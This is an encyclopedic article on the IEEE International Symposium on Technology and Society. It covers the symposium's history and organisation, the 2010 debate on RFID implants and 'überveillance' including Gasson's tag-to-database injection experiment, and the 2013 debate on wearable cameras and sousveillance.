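# The IEEE International Symposium on Technology and Society (ISTAS): history, surveillance debates and AI themes

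## What ISTAS is, and where and on what it has met since 1989

The IEEE International Symposium on Technology and Society (ISTAS) is a yearly academic conference on the social effects of technology. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a worldwide professional association that publishes research and technical standards. Most of its specialist societies cover one branch of engineering, such as industrial electronics or reliability. The Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) studies the consequences of every branch, and ISTAS is its main conference. SSIT lists 34 editions, the first in Los Angeles in 1989 and the latest in Thiruvananthapuram, India, in October 2026. It intends the meeting for philosophers, social scientists, entrepreneurs and policy makers as well as engineers.

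Each edition has its own host and theme, and local organisers have a large say in its subject. This is why the symposium could focus on crime prevention one year and engineering education the next, and why implanted tracking devices were prominent at the 2010 meeting and wearable cameras at the 2013 one.

### From a petition to a society

In early 1972 more than 600 IEEE members signed a petition for a new professional group. According to Kaufman's *A brief sketch of CSIT's history* (1977), they wanted it to promote among engineers "a sensitivity to the impact of their technology on society" and to find ways of predicting that impact. Kaufman described the petition as part of a wider push for IEEE to look after engineers' professional needs as well as their technical ones.

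The worry had been building for a decade. Andrews (2022), writing as SSIT's president in *50 Years of Good Trouble*, recalls headlines about nuclear war, pollution, unsafe products and ethical lapses in industry and government. An earlier president, Adamson (2015), in *SSIT Past and Future*, points to three works from 1962: Rachel Carson's on the insecticide DDT, E. F. Schumacher's on "intermediate technology" for developing countries, and Thomas Kuhn's on science as a human activity with human failings. Both presidents wrote more than forty years after the petition, so their accounts are better evidence of how SSIT understands its origins than of what the petitioners had been reading.

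SSIT's own pages give different years for the committee's founding. A short history by IEEE SSIT gives 1971. The society's anniversary page, IEEE SSIT's *SSIT Celebrates Five Decades* (2022), gives 1972 and links to the minutes of 24 June that year, when IEEE's Technical Activities Board set up the Committee on Social Implications of Technology (CSIT). The later date is almost certainly right. IEEE's index of the society's minutes also starts with a meeting on 24 June 1972, at the Commodore Hotel in New York, and Kaufman dates the petition for the committee to February 1972, which would be odd if the committee already existed.

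The first newsletter set out five aims under the title *IEEE Committee on Social Implications of Technology* (1972). The committee would support social responsibility in engineering practice, promote understanding of how technology and society interact, and foster "study, discussion and appropriate action". It would also develop ways to predict and evaluate the effects of technology and act to carry out its programmes.

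SSIT can hold a symposium without settling how far a body inside IEEE can go beyond study and discussion, a question that has remained open. In July 2011 its board discussed leaving IEEE, according to the minutes in IEEE SSIT's *Board of Governors Meeting* (2011). Steve Unger argued that belonging to IEEE brought heavy overheads and restricted the positions SSIT could take. Lewis Terman, a former IEEE president, wanted SSIT to stay, and the board took no action. In 2022 Andrews was still asking whether the society should start writing policy briefs.

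On 12 January 1981, IEEE's Executive Committee agreed to let the committee become a society, SSIT. *News, notes, and comments* (1981) sets out the conditions: SSIT needed an acceptable constitution within six months, it must not duplicate the work of other IEEE bodies, and its field had to include the history of electrical technology's effects on society. SSIT came into being in 1982. Its members have always been a mixed group. Stephan (2006), in *Notes for a History of the IEEE Society*, describes engineers of many specialisms alongside people from other professions, few of whom joined IEEE mainly for SSIT.

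### Thirty-four editions

The society's list of symposia begins in 1989, seven years after the society itself, and includes no earlier meeting under another name. ISTAS met again in 1991, 1993 and 1996, and has met every year since. These eleven editions give an idea of the range:

| Year | Place | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Los Angeles, US | A Delicate Balance: Technics, Culture and Consequences |
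| 1996 | Princeton, US | Technical Expertise and Public Decisions |
| 1998 | South Bend, US | Wiring the World: The Impact of Information Technology on Society |
| 2003 | Amsterdam, Netherlands | Technology, Crime Prevention, and Security |
| 2010 | Wollongong, Australia | Social Implications of Emerging Technologies |
| 2013 | Toronto, Canada | Smart World – living in a smart world – people as sensors |
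| 2018 | Washington, DC, US | Technology, Ethics and Policy |
| 2020 | Phoenix, US (virtual) | Public Interest Technology |
| 2024 | Puebla, Mexico | Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) |
| 2025 | Santa Clara, US | AI Evolution and Revolution |
| 2026 | Thiruvananthapuram, India | None listed |

ISTAS met mostly in the United States for its first two decades. Of the 19 editions up to 2011, six took place elsewhere: in Toronto, Glasgow, Rome, Amsterdam, the Canadian province of New Brunswick and Wollongong. Of the 15 since then, ten have had hosts outside the United States, counting the three virtual editions of 2020 to 2022 under their nominal hosts (Phoenix, Waterloo in Canada, and Hong Kong). The proportion is the same without those three, at eight of twelve. Wollongong was the first host outside North America and Europe, and ISTAS has yet to meet in Africa or South America.

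The themes have also changed, though less neatly. The early ones were broad questions about technology as a whole, such as how to prepare for a sustainable society (1991), who bears the costs and who gets the benefits (1993), and what experts should contribute to public decisions (1996). Universities and the training of engineers were the theme in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Information technology was first the theme in 1998, then again in 2002 and 2008. Security was the theme in 2003 and 2005, disasters in 2006, and risk in 2007. The word "ethics" appears in five of the six titles from 2014 to 2019. Global development was the theme in 2023, and AI in 2024 and 2025.

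The symposium has kept its older subjects while adding new ones. Sustainability was in the title in 1991, 2009 and 2019. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, hosted the 2007 edition, and its *International Symposium on Technology and Society* lists energy among the symposium's regular subjects, along with engineering ethics, public policy and "peace technology", although energy has never been in a title. According to Andrews, the founders' concerns are labelled "traditional SSIT topics" at the annual conference and now share the programme with privacy and the manipulation of social media.

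### How an edition is made

IEEE SSIT starts by inviting bids to host the symposium. In its call for organisers for 2026 and later years, it asked interested members to contact its conferences chair, who would send them a guide to running the event, an outline of what a proposal should contain and a template. The society tries to plan two to four years ahead.

A proposal then needs several approvals. SSIT's board accepts the host, the society and the host institution agree a memorandum of understanding, and the budget goes first to SSIT's conference committee and then to IEEE. IEEE SSIT's *Minutes of the meeting of the Board of Governors* (2006) shows two future editions at different stages of this process in June 2006. The Las Vegas organisers, a year ahead of their meeting, had their memorandum ready to sign. The 2008 edition in Canada was going more slowly because its agreement had to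 be between IEEE and the Canadian government. IEEE may have changed the details since.

Sometimes the board has no host lined up for the next ISTAS. In July 2011 it did not know whether there would be a 2012 symposium. Australian members of SSIT were planning a separate conference in Singapore, at no financial risk to the society, and by October the plan was for that meeting to double as ISTAS, according to the next set of minutes, IEEE SSIT's *Board of Governors Meeting* (2011). The following summer the board had nothing scheduled for 2013, according to IEEE SSIT's *Board of Governors Meeting* (2012). IEEE SSIT's *SSIT BoG Minutes* (2012) shows that the board had approved the Toronto proposal by e-mail before it met on 3 November. That left the organisers between eight and eleven months to prepare. For 2014 the board gave the ISTAS name to an ethics symposium that other volunteers were already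 preparing in Chicago, according to IEEE SSIT's *SSIT BoG Minutes* (2013).

So the shift to international venues after 2011 was partly due to chance. The board had a rotation in mind, and in October 2011 it noted that the 2012 meeting would normally go to IEEE's Region 8, which covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It let Singapore go ahead because it expected to hold an ethics meeting in Region 8, probably in Israel, in 2013. The 2013 meeting went to Toronto instead, and Region 8's turn came in 2015, in Dublin.

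The local chairs set the theme of each symposium, and a partner organisation can steer it towards its own interests. This seems to have happened with the security theme of the 2003 meeting in Amsterdam, though that theme may also have been partly a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. IEEE SSIT's *Minutes of the meeting of the Board of Governors (BOG)* (2002) record that SSIT was organising the meeting with a group called Crime Prevention through Environmental Design, under the working title "Technology and Security". SSIT would provide the critical analysis, and a Dutch organiser, Hin Oey, would look after the crime-prevention professionals. By the time the meeting took place, "Crime Prevention" was in the title.

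An edition's theme can also change after its call for papers. The organisers of the 2011 edition in Chicago told the board they had issued a call on "Overcoming Social Barriers With Computing" (IEEE SSIT, *Board of Governors Meeting*, 2010). The society's list now gives the theme as the much vaguer "Interactions of Technology Society".

The 2025 edition shows the remaining steps. Santa Clara University was the host. The flyer from IEEE (2025) names as chair Maureen Vavra, who also chaired the local SSIT chapter, and as programme co-chairs Ahmed Amer of the university and Sanjay Samuel of IEEE's Seattle section. They invited work on AI in five areas: ethics and governance, healthcare, the future of work, environmental sustainability, and culture and the arts. IEEE's *ISTAS25 Call for Papers* (2025) offered authors several ways in:

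- full papers of 6 to 8 pages, which go through peer review and which the organisers then consider for publication in IEEE Xplore, IEEE's online library;
- short papers of 2 to 4 pages, for early findings, perspectives or projects;
- one-page abstracts for student posters, which a student committee looks over without formal peer review;
- two-page proposals for workshops, tutorials and special sessions.

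Authors used IEEE's standard template and submitted through EasyChair, a web service for managing conference papers. Abstracts were due on 16 May, two weeks later than first announced, and full papers on 23 May. Authors were to hear the outcome by 15 June and send final versions by 11 July. The symposium opened on 10 September.

Under that timetable, reviewers had about three weeks to assess full papers. The organisers of the 2011 edition had allowed three months, from 19 November to 20 February. Three weeks is enough to judge whether a paper is relevant, clear and reasonably argued, but hardly enough to ask for new data or a second round of revision, so acceptance is not a strong endorsement of a paper's results.

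Acceptance doesn't guarantee publication. The organisers of the 2002 symposium in Raleigh accepted 90 papers, enough for a 700-page volume, but only 50 authors sent in a final text.

### Attendance and money

These are small meetings. Raleigh had about 120 registrants, and the 2006 edition in New York had about 45 paying attendees. Cunningham, Cunningham and Cardinale (2019) report "over 118 delegates" from the United States, Canada, Europe and Latin America in *IEEE ISTAS 2019*, their account of the 2019 edition, which Tufts University hosted near Boston. Ten other parts of IEEE, including its standards body and six of its societies, were technical co-sponsors. The programme included paper sessions and four plenary panels, on sustainable development, ethical standards, the work of neighbouring IEEE societies and brain technology. The organisers describe the feedback as very positive and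 give no figures for costs.

The 2011 organisers budgeted $9,080, including $5,520 for food, rooms and a shuttle bus and $1,000 for the single keynote speaker's travel. SSIT members who registered early would pay $200 and students $100. With 60 people, the meeting would take in $11,950, enough to cover its costs and a planned surplus of 30%. The actual surplus was $2,000 to $3,000, close to what they had planned.

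A sum like that made little difference to the society, which lost about $50,000 in 2011. IEEE was charging it $90,000 to $100,000 a year for administration, and its reserves were shrinking. In 2012 a committee of IEEE's Technical Activities Board reviewed SSIT because it had weak finances, few members and few conferences. The reviewers thought the society had an important place in IEEE and warned that simply cutting costs would end in a "death spiral". They wanted a five-year plan and more focus on conferences. These problems help explain why the board welcomed a Singapore meeting that would pay for itself, and was content with a 10% financial stake in the 2014 Chicago symposium. SSIT now describes itself as the sole financial sponsor of the series, but it was not the only financial sponsor of every edition.

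### What local control does to continuity

Handing each edition to a new team helps a society run by volunteers, because the host brings rooms, local money and people who would never have travelled to New Jersey. But the society loses organising experience between editions. In July 2011 the board considered a standing committee that would keep past organisers involved and give successive symposia "advice and corporate memory", but it deferred the idea for further discussion.

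Continuity has come instead from individuals who organised several editions. Paul and Miriam Cunningham ran those of 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2019, three of which had ethics in the title. Joseph Herkert chaired or co-chaired in 2002, 2009 and 2014. Katina Michael was programme chair in 2010 and 2013, the two years in which surveillance was most prominent, and chaired the 2020 edition. Apparent shifts in the symposium's themes may just reflect who was organising it at the time.

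It also means that no edition has to take up the questions of the one before. A bold claim made in Wollongong could go unanswered at the next meeting because a different team in Chicago was interested in something else. The titles are also an unreliable guide to what people discussed. The 2019 edition was officially about sustainable development and ethics, but it had a panel on AI and privacy and a workshop on bias in AI-based recruitment, five years before AI became the theme. The call for 2011 listed implants and military robots among its example topics.

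### Where the papers end up

Each symposium's papers are published as its proceedings. SSIT distributed the 2006 proceedings on CD, and the 2011 organisers chose electronic proceedings to save money. The papers now go into the IEEE Xplore online library, though not always promptly or accurately. In June 2006 the library listed the previous year's symposium under the wrong title, and in March 2013, five months after the Singapore meeting, a volunteer was still working to get that meeting's papers added.

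SSIT also publishes a magazine and a journal. *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, a quarterly published since March 1982, mixes refereed and non-refereed articles, so a piece in it may be research or opinion. IEEE SSIT's *SSIT Brochure 2025* (2025) lists the journal, *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, beside the magazine. IEEE publications called "transactions" print only refereed papers, as SSIT's publications committee pointed out in 2010 when it considered, and rejected, turning the magazine into one. Work from the symposium can later appear in either publication. In 2012, for example, the magazine's editors were expecting a special issue to come out of that year's symposium in Singapore. An argument first made at ISTAS may therefore exist in more than one version, and the later one may have had a longer review.

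## Implants and überveillance at the 2010 symposium in Wollongong

ISTAS met in Wollongong, near Sydney, from 7 to 9 June 2010. IEEE's call for papers listed "uberveillance" among the topics. The word was four years old, and its main promoters were M. G. Michael and Katina Michael of the University of Wollongong, which hosted the symposium. Katina Michael was also the programme chair. Mark Gasson's *Human Enhancement* (2010) was the paper that attracted the press. Gasson, an engineer at the University of Reading in Britain, had put a computer virus on a chip in his own hand, and argued that this made him the first human infected by a computer virus.

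### What überveillance means

The word "überveillance" came out of a guest lecture that M. G. Michael gave at Wollongong in May 2006. M. G. Michael (2014) recalls in *On the "Birth" of Uberveillance* that a former student asked at question time where all this surveillance was heading. Michael and Michael define the word in *A Note on Überveillance* as an exaggerated, omnipresent electronic surveillance that is "always on" and "always with you". It is always with you because the technology, in its ultimate form, is inside the body.

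Two older terms, surveillance and dataveillance, help explain überveillance. Clarke (2021), an Australian information systems specialist, defines surveillance as the systematic investigation or monitoring of people's actions or communications. The French root means "watching over", and the watcher normally has authority over the person watched. Steve Mann's term "sousveillance", prominent at the 2013 symposium, describes the reverse. Clarke coined "dataveillance" in 1986 to describe monitoring people through their data records, for example by matching files from several agencies or building a profile from them. Monitoring records costs far less than watching people directly, so an organisation can track many more people.

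Überveillance differs from camera surveillance and dataveillance in that the sensor is inside the body. Someone can walk out of a camera's view, or pay cash to stay out of a database, but can't leave an implant behind. The implant still produces data, so in practice überveillance would be dataveillance with a source under the skin. Monahan and Wall's *Somatic Surveillance* discusses a related idea, sensors on or in the body that turn people into "nodes" on a network.

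The Michaels warn that such a system could be omnipresent without being omniscient. A device can record that a man spent an hour at a clinic without revealing that he was visiting a friend. Katina Michael described überveillance to Coda Story as "Big Brother on the inside looking out" and open to misinformation. She also expected the pressure to accept implants to be presented as care, with implants offered to prisoners and to people with dementia or schizophrenia.

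### What the 2010 papers did with the idea

The table of contents of the proceedings (IEEE, 2010) lists 57 papers, none with "überveillance" in its title. Five are about implants or the people and animals that carry them, and at least six are about location services and positioning, mostly through phones and satellite navigation. The organisers had included "überveillance" in the call for papers, but judging by the titles, few authors made it their subject.

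In the invited keynote *Cyborg rights*, Clarke (2010) predicted that people with missing capabilities would claim a right to prostheses and that others would claim a right to enhance themselves. Katherine Albrecht reviewed reports of tumours around microchips in laboratory rodents and dogs. M. G. Michael contributed a paper on the number 666 in the Book of Revelation, a subject connected to religious objections to implants. When Kevin Warwick of Reading had a tag implanted in 1998, some members of the public called it the work of the devil, and Gasson's paper quotes the Revelation passage about a mark on the right hand that people would need to buy or sell.

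Amal Graafstra, a hobbyist with RFID implants, wrote a paper with the Michaels. An RFID tag is a small chip that sends stored data by radio to a nearby reader. *Amal Graafstra The Do-It-Yourselfer RFID Implantee* (Ip, Michael and Michael, 2008), an earlier case study, found that hobbyists like Graafstra were usually critical of commercial implant services and cared a good deal about consent. This is some evidence against assuming that everyone with an implant has been duped, but hobbyists who understand the technology are a poor guide to employees or patients who don't.

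The symposium paper closest to a test of the überveillance forecast was Michael and Michael's (2010) *The diffusion of RFID implants for access control and epayments*, about the Baja Beach Club, a nightclub in Barcelona. The club offered customers an implant they could use to enter the VIP area and pay for drinks. Michael and Michael found that the implant worked for the club's patrons, but that its complexity during trials held back wider use. They described worldwide uptake for access control as poor, but suggested this might be only a short-term trend.

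### Gasson's experiment

On 16 March 2009 a surgeon injected a glass-capsule tag into Gasson's left hand, near the thumb. Older implantable tags could only send a fixed identification number. This one also had 2,048 bits of memory that a tag reader could rewrite, enough for about two sentences of text.

The tag opened doors at the University of Reading, and Gasson's phone had a tag reader so that the phone would work only for him. The tag also carried a profile of his movements and preferences. The building's database held the same profile, but the copy on the tag meant that a different building could read it and adjust to him when he arrived.

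Whenever a tag came near a reader, the system copied the tag's profile into a database field for the user's old profile. It then compared this with the user's updated profile and, if they differed, could write the update to the tag. The copying step was vulnerable because the system inserted the tag's text directly into a database command, so the database would also run any instructions in that text. Programmers call this an SQL injection, after the language used for database commands.

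Gasson stored such instructions on the tag. When the reader passed them on, the database saved the opening characters as the old profile, as it normally would, and then overwrote the updated profile with a copy of the malicious text. The text also disabled the condition that limited the change to Gasson's record, so the database made the same change for every user. The next time users scanned their tags, they would probably receive the code as a routine update. An extra instruction redirected the administrators' web browser to another site, which made the damage harder to repair.

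Gasson was the only participant. The paper shows database records for four tags before and after the attack, and all four contain the code afterwards. It gives no count of other people's tags that actually received the code. Gasson told Schaffhauser (2010), in *How Secure Is Your Smart Implant?*, that in a second experiment an infected building system passed the code to the implant. Together, the two experiments covered both halves of the cycle, from tag to database and from database to tag.

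Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam had already used this method in 2006 to contaminate a database from a tag on a sticky label. They had also shown more harmful effects, including unauthorised access. Gasson explains that most implantable tags at that time could not carry the attack because they had little or no writable memory. His contribution to security was to show that this had changed.

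### Was Gasson infected?

Gasson argues that a virus on an implanted device has infected a human, because people with implants come to regard the device as part of their body. He counts the implanted tag as a simple computer because it stores and exchanges data, and the code on it as a virus because it copied itself.

The weakest step technically is calling the tag a computer. Jeff Debrosse of the security company ESET wrote on its site WeLiveSecurity that the tag had merely stored some bytes, as a text file could. He was right about the tag, because the database ran the code. But he went too far in suggesting that someone would have to build a new system to use the stored bytes. That would be true of his example, an ordinary compiled program, but database instructions are just text, and a carelessly written system will run them as they arrive. Gasson didn't really need the tag to be a computer.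 People call files and memory sticks infected even though they don't run anything by themselves, and the tag was infected in that sense.

The code copied itself, which is enough to call it a virus. Graham Cluley, then at the security firm Sophos, objected in *Scaremongering scientist claims to have infected himself with computer virus* that it could do nothing unless the software behind the reader had a vulnerability. He thought this an unlikely chain of events. A virus generally needs a susceptible host, and the Amsterdam and Reading experiments had each supplied one. His objection is a good reason to think the risk was small in 2010, but it doesn't show that the code wasn't a virus.

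Cluley said it made no difference whether a chip was under the skin or in the lining of a jacket, and he was right about how the code spread. But Gasson told Schaffhauser that critics who said "you could have shown that on the bench" were missing the point, because he had wanted to know what it was like. He compared the experience to having one's house burgled, and called losing control of a device that you can't leave on your desk "a horribly violating experience".

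This is honest testimony from one man who had designed the experiment and believed in its importance. It supports the claim that an implant can feel like part of the body, as earlier recipients had also reported, but not that the implant is part of the body, still less that whatever happens to it happens to the person. Gasson himself said that people come to treat contact lenses in much the same way, and hardly anyone would call a scratched lens an injured eye. "The first human infected" is therefore best read as a proposal to use the word "infected" more broadly.

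Gasson also blamed journalists for the backlash. This was partly fair, since he had never claimed that the virus could spread to a pacemaker. But the claim about the first infected human appeared in both his university's press statement and his own abstract.

### The security finding and the claim about rights

The security finding still holds. A system should treat whatever a tag sends as untrusted data and never run it as a command. This fix is made in the database software and is the same for an implant as for a plastic door card. A compromised implant is harder to replace, however, because removing it requires a medical procedure, whereas a card can be cancelled in a minute.

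Gasson's second conclusion was about bodily integrity, the right to decide what happens to one's own body and to keep others from harming it. He argued that if the implant belongs to the body, then infecting it infringes that right. His experiment can't show this, because he infected his own tag and so infringed nobody's right. The legal case also doesn't depend on how the wearer feels. Someone who disabled a stranger's pacemaker would do grave physical harm even if the stranger had always thought of it as a foreign object. Infecting an implanted tag that opens doors does no comparable harm, so the argument has to rest almost entirely on the wearer's sense of violation.

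Medical implants raise both questions. Gasson said that most of them communicated wirelessly and had little or no access control, though he knew of none at immediate risk. Despite his scorn, Debrosse agreed that the implications deserved attention and mentioned researchers who had discussed disabling pacemakers remotely in 2008.

### Can an implanted tag track its wearer?

RFID tags like Gasson's cannot track a person continuously. They have no battery and transmit only when a reader's radio field powers them. According to Gasson's paper, the idea of using RFID for covert round-the-clock tracking "betrays a fundamental misunderstanding of the limitations of the technology".

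A building full of readers, however, can track a person with an implant. In 1998 the Reading system followed Warwick from room to room, unlocking doors and turning on lights, because his colleagues had installed the equipment to do it. It produced a list of times and places, but only within the area the network covered. An employer could learn a lot from such a list, but could get the same one from a door card.

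An RFID implant therefore meets only half of the Michaels' definition, because it is always with you but not always on. A mobile phone comes closer to being always on, but its owner can put it down. Gasson thought it was more worrying that implanted tags are hard to revoke and that people might carry one without knowing it. Manufacturers could put tags in artificial hips or breast implants so that doctors could identify a faulty batch without surgery, and the patient would have a readable chip for life.

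### Implants since 2010

In 2014 M. G. Michael wrote that most people in the debate expected an "uberveillance society" to emerge "sooner rather than later". In 2017 Katina Michael reported in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* that she had asked an audience of more than 50 technically minded people at an IEEE congress in Sydney whether they would get chipped, and only four raised their hands. She contrasted this with a survey of 10,000 people in which 70 per cent would consider treatments to enhance brain and body if it helped their job prospects. The questions are too different for either result to refute the other, and a show of hands is weak evidence.

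Adoption has remained low for well over a decade since the Michaels' paper, though they thought the poor uptake might be temporary. More than 50,000 people worldwide had RFID implants as of 2024, according to the Washington State Standard's *Businesses can’t require microchip implants for workers under new Washington law* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration had approved an implantable tag for people twenty years earlier. In 2017 the Wisconsin firm Three Square Market offered its staff chips that opened doors and worked the vending machine, but no American company requires them, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Washington state wants to keep employers from microchipping workers*.

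US states have still passed laws against compulsory chipping at work. Wisconsin passed the first in 2006, the year M. G. Michael coined "überveillance", and Washington became the fourteenth state with such a law in March 2026. Washington's law took effect on 11 June and bars employers from requesting that workers get an implant, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Workers may still choose to get one. Nevada also bans voluntary chipping, the Tacoma Daily Index reports.

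Joel McEntire, a Washington legislator, thought the ban on employers raising the subject of chip implants was an overreaction to something that hadn't happened. The sponsor, Brianna Thomas, replied that a conversation started by the boss leaves room for coercion. Thomas's argument is stronger because, as the privacy scholar Michael Zimmer told Gioino, a worker offered an optional chip may still wonder how refusing will affect their job.

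The law covers only devices under the skin, so it would not cover the wristband Amazon patented in 2017 to guide warehouse workers' hands, or the sensors it used in 2020 to sound an alarm when workers came within six feet of each other. Whether these devices count as überveillance depends on how broadly one reads the word. Clarke, who calls the concept "capable of multiple interpretations", reports that M. G. Michael uses it for devices "affixed onto" the body as well as implanted in it. On that reading Michael's forecast looks much more accurate, since many people now wear a networked sensor all day. But that reading also leaves out what made the idea distinctive in 2006, which was that the wearer can't take the device off.

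## Wearable cameras and sousveillance at the 2013 symposium in Toronto

ISTAS met at the University of Toronto from 27 to 29 June 2013 to discuss "people as sensors". The general chair was Steve Mann, an engineering professor at the university who had been building and wearing computers with cameras since the late 1970s. SSIT's *Call for Delegates and Patrons*, published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), noted that streetlights, meters and even toilets were acquiring sensors, and asked what would happen once people wore them too. The meeting was large for ISTAS, and *Emergent Themes*, a data paper on the event, reports "hundreds of delegates" and a "Sousveillance walk across the city".

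The symposium was well timed, since Google had announced Glass in 2012 and the first outside testers got theirs in the spring of 2013. Glass was a spectacle frame with a camera and a small display above one eye. The call for papers, which ISPR's *Call* reproduces, listed "Google Glasses" among its topics. In *Eye Am a Camera*, a 2012 essay for TIME, Mann described a similar device that he had completed in 1999. He predicted that such glasses would "transform society" because ordinary people would record the authorities and shops that were already recording them.

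The University of Toronto (2013) reported on three keynotes from the first morning. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had become a director of engineering at Google, spoke by video link from California. He argued that technology advances exponentially, though people expect a constant pace, and that computers would eventually go inside the brain. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, asked why nothing like HAL, the computer in *2001*, existed yet, and said machines would need more common sense. In the keynote about cameras, Mann called sousveillance "the veillance of integrity, of honesty".

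### Telling surveillance from sousveillance

Ali and Mann (2013) made the symposium's fullest argument for sousveillance in *The inevitability of the transition from a surveillance-society to a veillance-society*. The legal philosopher John Danaher set out their definitions in a two-part critique for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. "Veillance" is their neutral word for watching a person by any means, including collecting data. Surveillance is monitoring by someone in a position of authority over the person watched, while sousveillance is monitoring by someone without that authority. A glance doesn't count as either, because the watcher has to transmit or record something.

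Ali and Mann define authority as both the ability and the legitimacy to impose one's will on the other person. Danaher would drop "legitimacy", because the worst surveillance often comes from people who have power over others but no right to it. Including the word also has the absurd result that illegal phone-tapping by a secret police force would be sousveillance, because the force has no legitimate authority to do it.

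Mann has also drawn the line in two other ways. One depends on whether the watcher takes part in the activity, as Danaher explains in *Sousveillance and Surveillance* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The other depends on where the camera is: Ali and Mann's abstract associates surveillance with cameras on buildings and land, and sousveillance with cameras on individual people. The three tests often agree, but not always:

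| Case | Who has authority? | Who takes part? | Where is the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's ceiling camera | Surveillance | Surveillance, unless the owner watching is also serving | Surveillance |
| A customer filming the staff who serve them | Sousveillance | Sousveillance | Sousveillance |
| A police officer's body camera | Surveillance | Sousveillance | Sousveillance |

Police body cameras are hard to classify. The officer wears the camera at eye or chest level and takes part in what it films, but can also arrest the person being filmed, and the police force keeps the recording. Calling this "watching from below" would ignore the power police have over the person filmed, so authority is the best of the three tests. Danaher also prefers the authority test, because the participation test would class protesters who film the police as surveillers.

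Who has authority can also be unclear. Danaher asks whether a small shopkeeper has authority over a rich businessman who comes in to buy cigarettes. The shopkeeper does in the sense relevant here, because he can tell the businessman to leave.

Thomsen (2019), in *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance*, argues that academics should abandon the word "sousveillance". One of Thomsen's counterexamples is a small farmer who puts up cameras against saboteurs from a giant farming company. The farmer is much the weaker party, but this is plainly surveillance. The authority test can account for this, because the farmer is in charge on the farm. It works less well for another example, a poor immigrant who stakes out a film star's holiday home to sell photographs to the tabloids. The photographer has no authority over the star, so the test counts this as sousveillance. That is acceptable if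 the word only describes who is watching whom, but it means that sousveillance has no special claim to integrity or honesty, contrary to what Mann said in his keynote.

### Places that film their visitors and forbid them to film

On 1 July 2012 Mann was eating with his family at a McDonald's on the Champs-Élysées in Paris. Mann (2012) writes in *McVeillance* that three employees physically assaulted him because he was wearing his camera glasses. The Associated Press (2012), citing his blog, reported that he had shown staff a doctor's note and documents about the device, and that they knocked it off his head and grabbed it. McDonald's said its workers feared he was recording people in violation of their privacy. Scientific American's *Professor Offers Proof that McDonald's Tried to Take His Google-Style Glasses* reports that the company interviewed several of them individually and rejected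 his version. Mann maintains that the glasses kept images only because they were damaged, and would otherwise have overwritten them.

Mann coined "McVeillance" for the policy he saw behind the incident, which was to use surveillance cameras while prohibiting other people from using their own. In its announcement, SSIT made a similar complaint about shops that ban cameras but display QR codes, which customers need a camera to read.

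He also tried to quantify McVeillance as the ratio of surveillance cameras to sousveillance cameras in a place. A restaurant with eight ceiling cameras and two customers carrying cameras scores four. It would score four whether it banned customers' cameras or welcomed them, so the ratio doesn't measure the prohibition he objected to. The ratio is also undefined when no customer has a camera, as would happen under an effective ban.

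The complaint, that whoever owns the only camera also controls the evidence, is better than the formula. Mann cites a security guard at an Edinburgh visitor attraction who used its cameras to follow a cleaner around the building and then sexually assaulted her. She said that footage had gone missing that could have proved the assault. Mann also speculates that surveillance may move crime up the social ladder, from pickpockets to the people behind the cameras, but he leaves measuring this to future research.

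Mann's proposed remedy was a right to film. After the incident, he backed a proposed New York law that would give sousveillance the same legal recognition as surveillance, according to the University of Toronto's *Mann argues for right to sousveillance in MIT Technology Review editorial*. A right to film addresses the restaurant's power over its customers but neglects the customers' power over one another. People at the next table have an interest in not appearing in a stranger's video, which McDonald's said it was protecting. Mann's answer is that a camera at eye level records only what people already expect others to see. But people also expect others to forget most of what they see, and a recording preserves it.

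In a later essay in *Sousveillant Cities and Media*, Mann, Havens and colleagues propose a narrower remedy, which is to require anyone who wants to use a recording against people to make the data open. If the data had to be open only to the people in the recording, the rule would fit the Edinburgh case well without requiring all diners to accept being filmed by one another.

### Why Ali and Mann thought mutual watching was inevitable

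Ali and Mann defended sousveillance and also predicted that it would prevail. Their argument starts from a problem about cooperation, which Danaher illustrates with David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help at harvest, but whoever gets help first has no selfish reason to return it. The other farmer foresees this, so neither helps and part of both crops rots.

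Recording is supposed to make people in this position harder to cheat. Ali and Mann don't explain how, so Danaher supplies a mechanism. A recording proves what each side promised, so a court or the neighbours can punish whoever breaks the promise. If both sides record, both have reason to be honest, and they make deals they would otherwise have avoided. Ali and Mann conclude that societies that reject sousveillance will be poorer than those that accept it. They argue that the practice has "positive survival characteristics" and that its widespread adoption is inevitable "in the long run, assuming that social and technological trends continue".

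They divide exchanges into those that recording leaves unaffected, those it helps and those it discourages. Recording makes a society richer only if the exchanges it makes possible are worth more than the exchanges it prevents plus the cost of recording. Danaher presents a weaker test, in which the case succeeds if the first two groups together are larger and more valuable than the third. That test is too easy to pass because it counts unaffected exchanges, such as buying a newspaper, which happen the same way with or without a camera.

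Danaher's main objection is that recording prevents some deals. Some exchanges depend on trust, and people show trust by accepting a risk. He imagines two chief executives negotiating a merger, and one asks the other to switch off the recorder before they settle the final terms. If they can't talk without collecting evidence against each other, the merger has poor prospects anyway. Nobody has counted how many exchanges are like this, and Ali and Mann's conclusion depends on there being few.

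They expected few because people would get used to being recorded. Danaher admits that the cameras on his train no longer bother him. But people will get used to sousveillance only if it becomes common, which is what the argument is meant to prove. Ali and Mann say it will become common because people gain from it, and they gain only if enough others agree to deal with someone who is recording them, whereas train passengers never had to agree to the cameras.

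But a practice can break the circle by starting where it is already useful and spreading as people grow familiar with it. Drivers, for instance, buy dashboard cameras to prove who caused an accident, and they don't need the other driver's consent. Sousveillance could therefore spread, but this is far from inevitable, because people in each new setting could still reject it.

### When recording helps the stronger side

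The second part of the critique, also at IEET, deals with hidden information. In the economist George Akerlof's example, only the seller of a used car knows whether it is any good. Buyers therefore offer a low price in case the car is bad, owners of good cars refuse it, and the bad cars are left on the market. Ali and Mann argue that a seller with a full record of the car's use could prove its quality.

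*The End of Asymmetric Information* (2015), by the economists Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen in Cato Unbound, provides independent support for this step. Tabarrok and Cowen describe recorders in cars whose data passes to the new owner when the car is sold, so a seller can prove, for example, that it was driven only on Sundays. They argue that hidden information no longer plausibly describes the used-car market.

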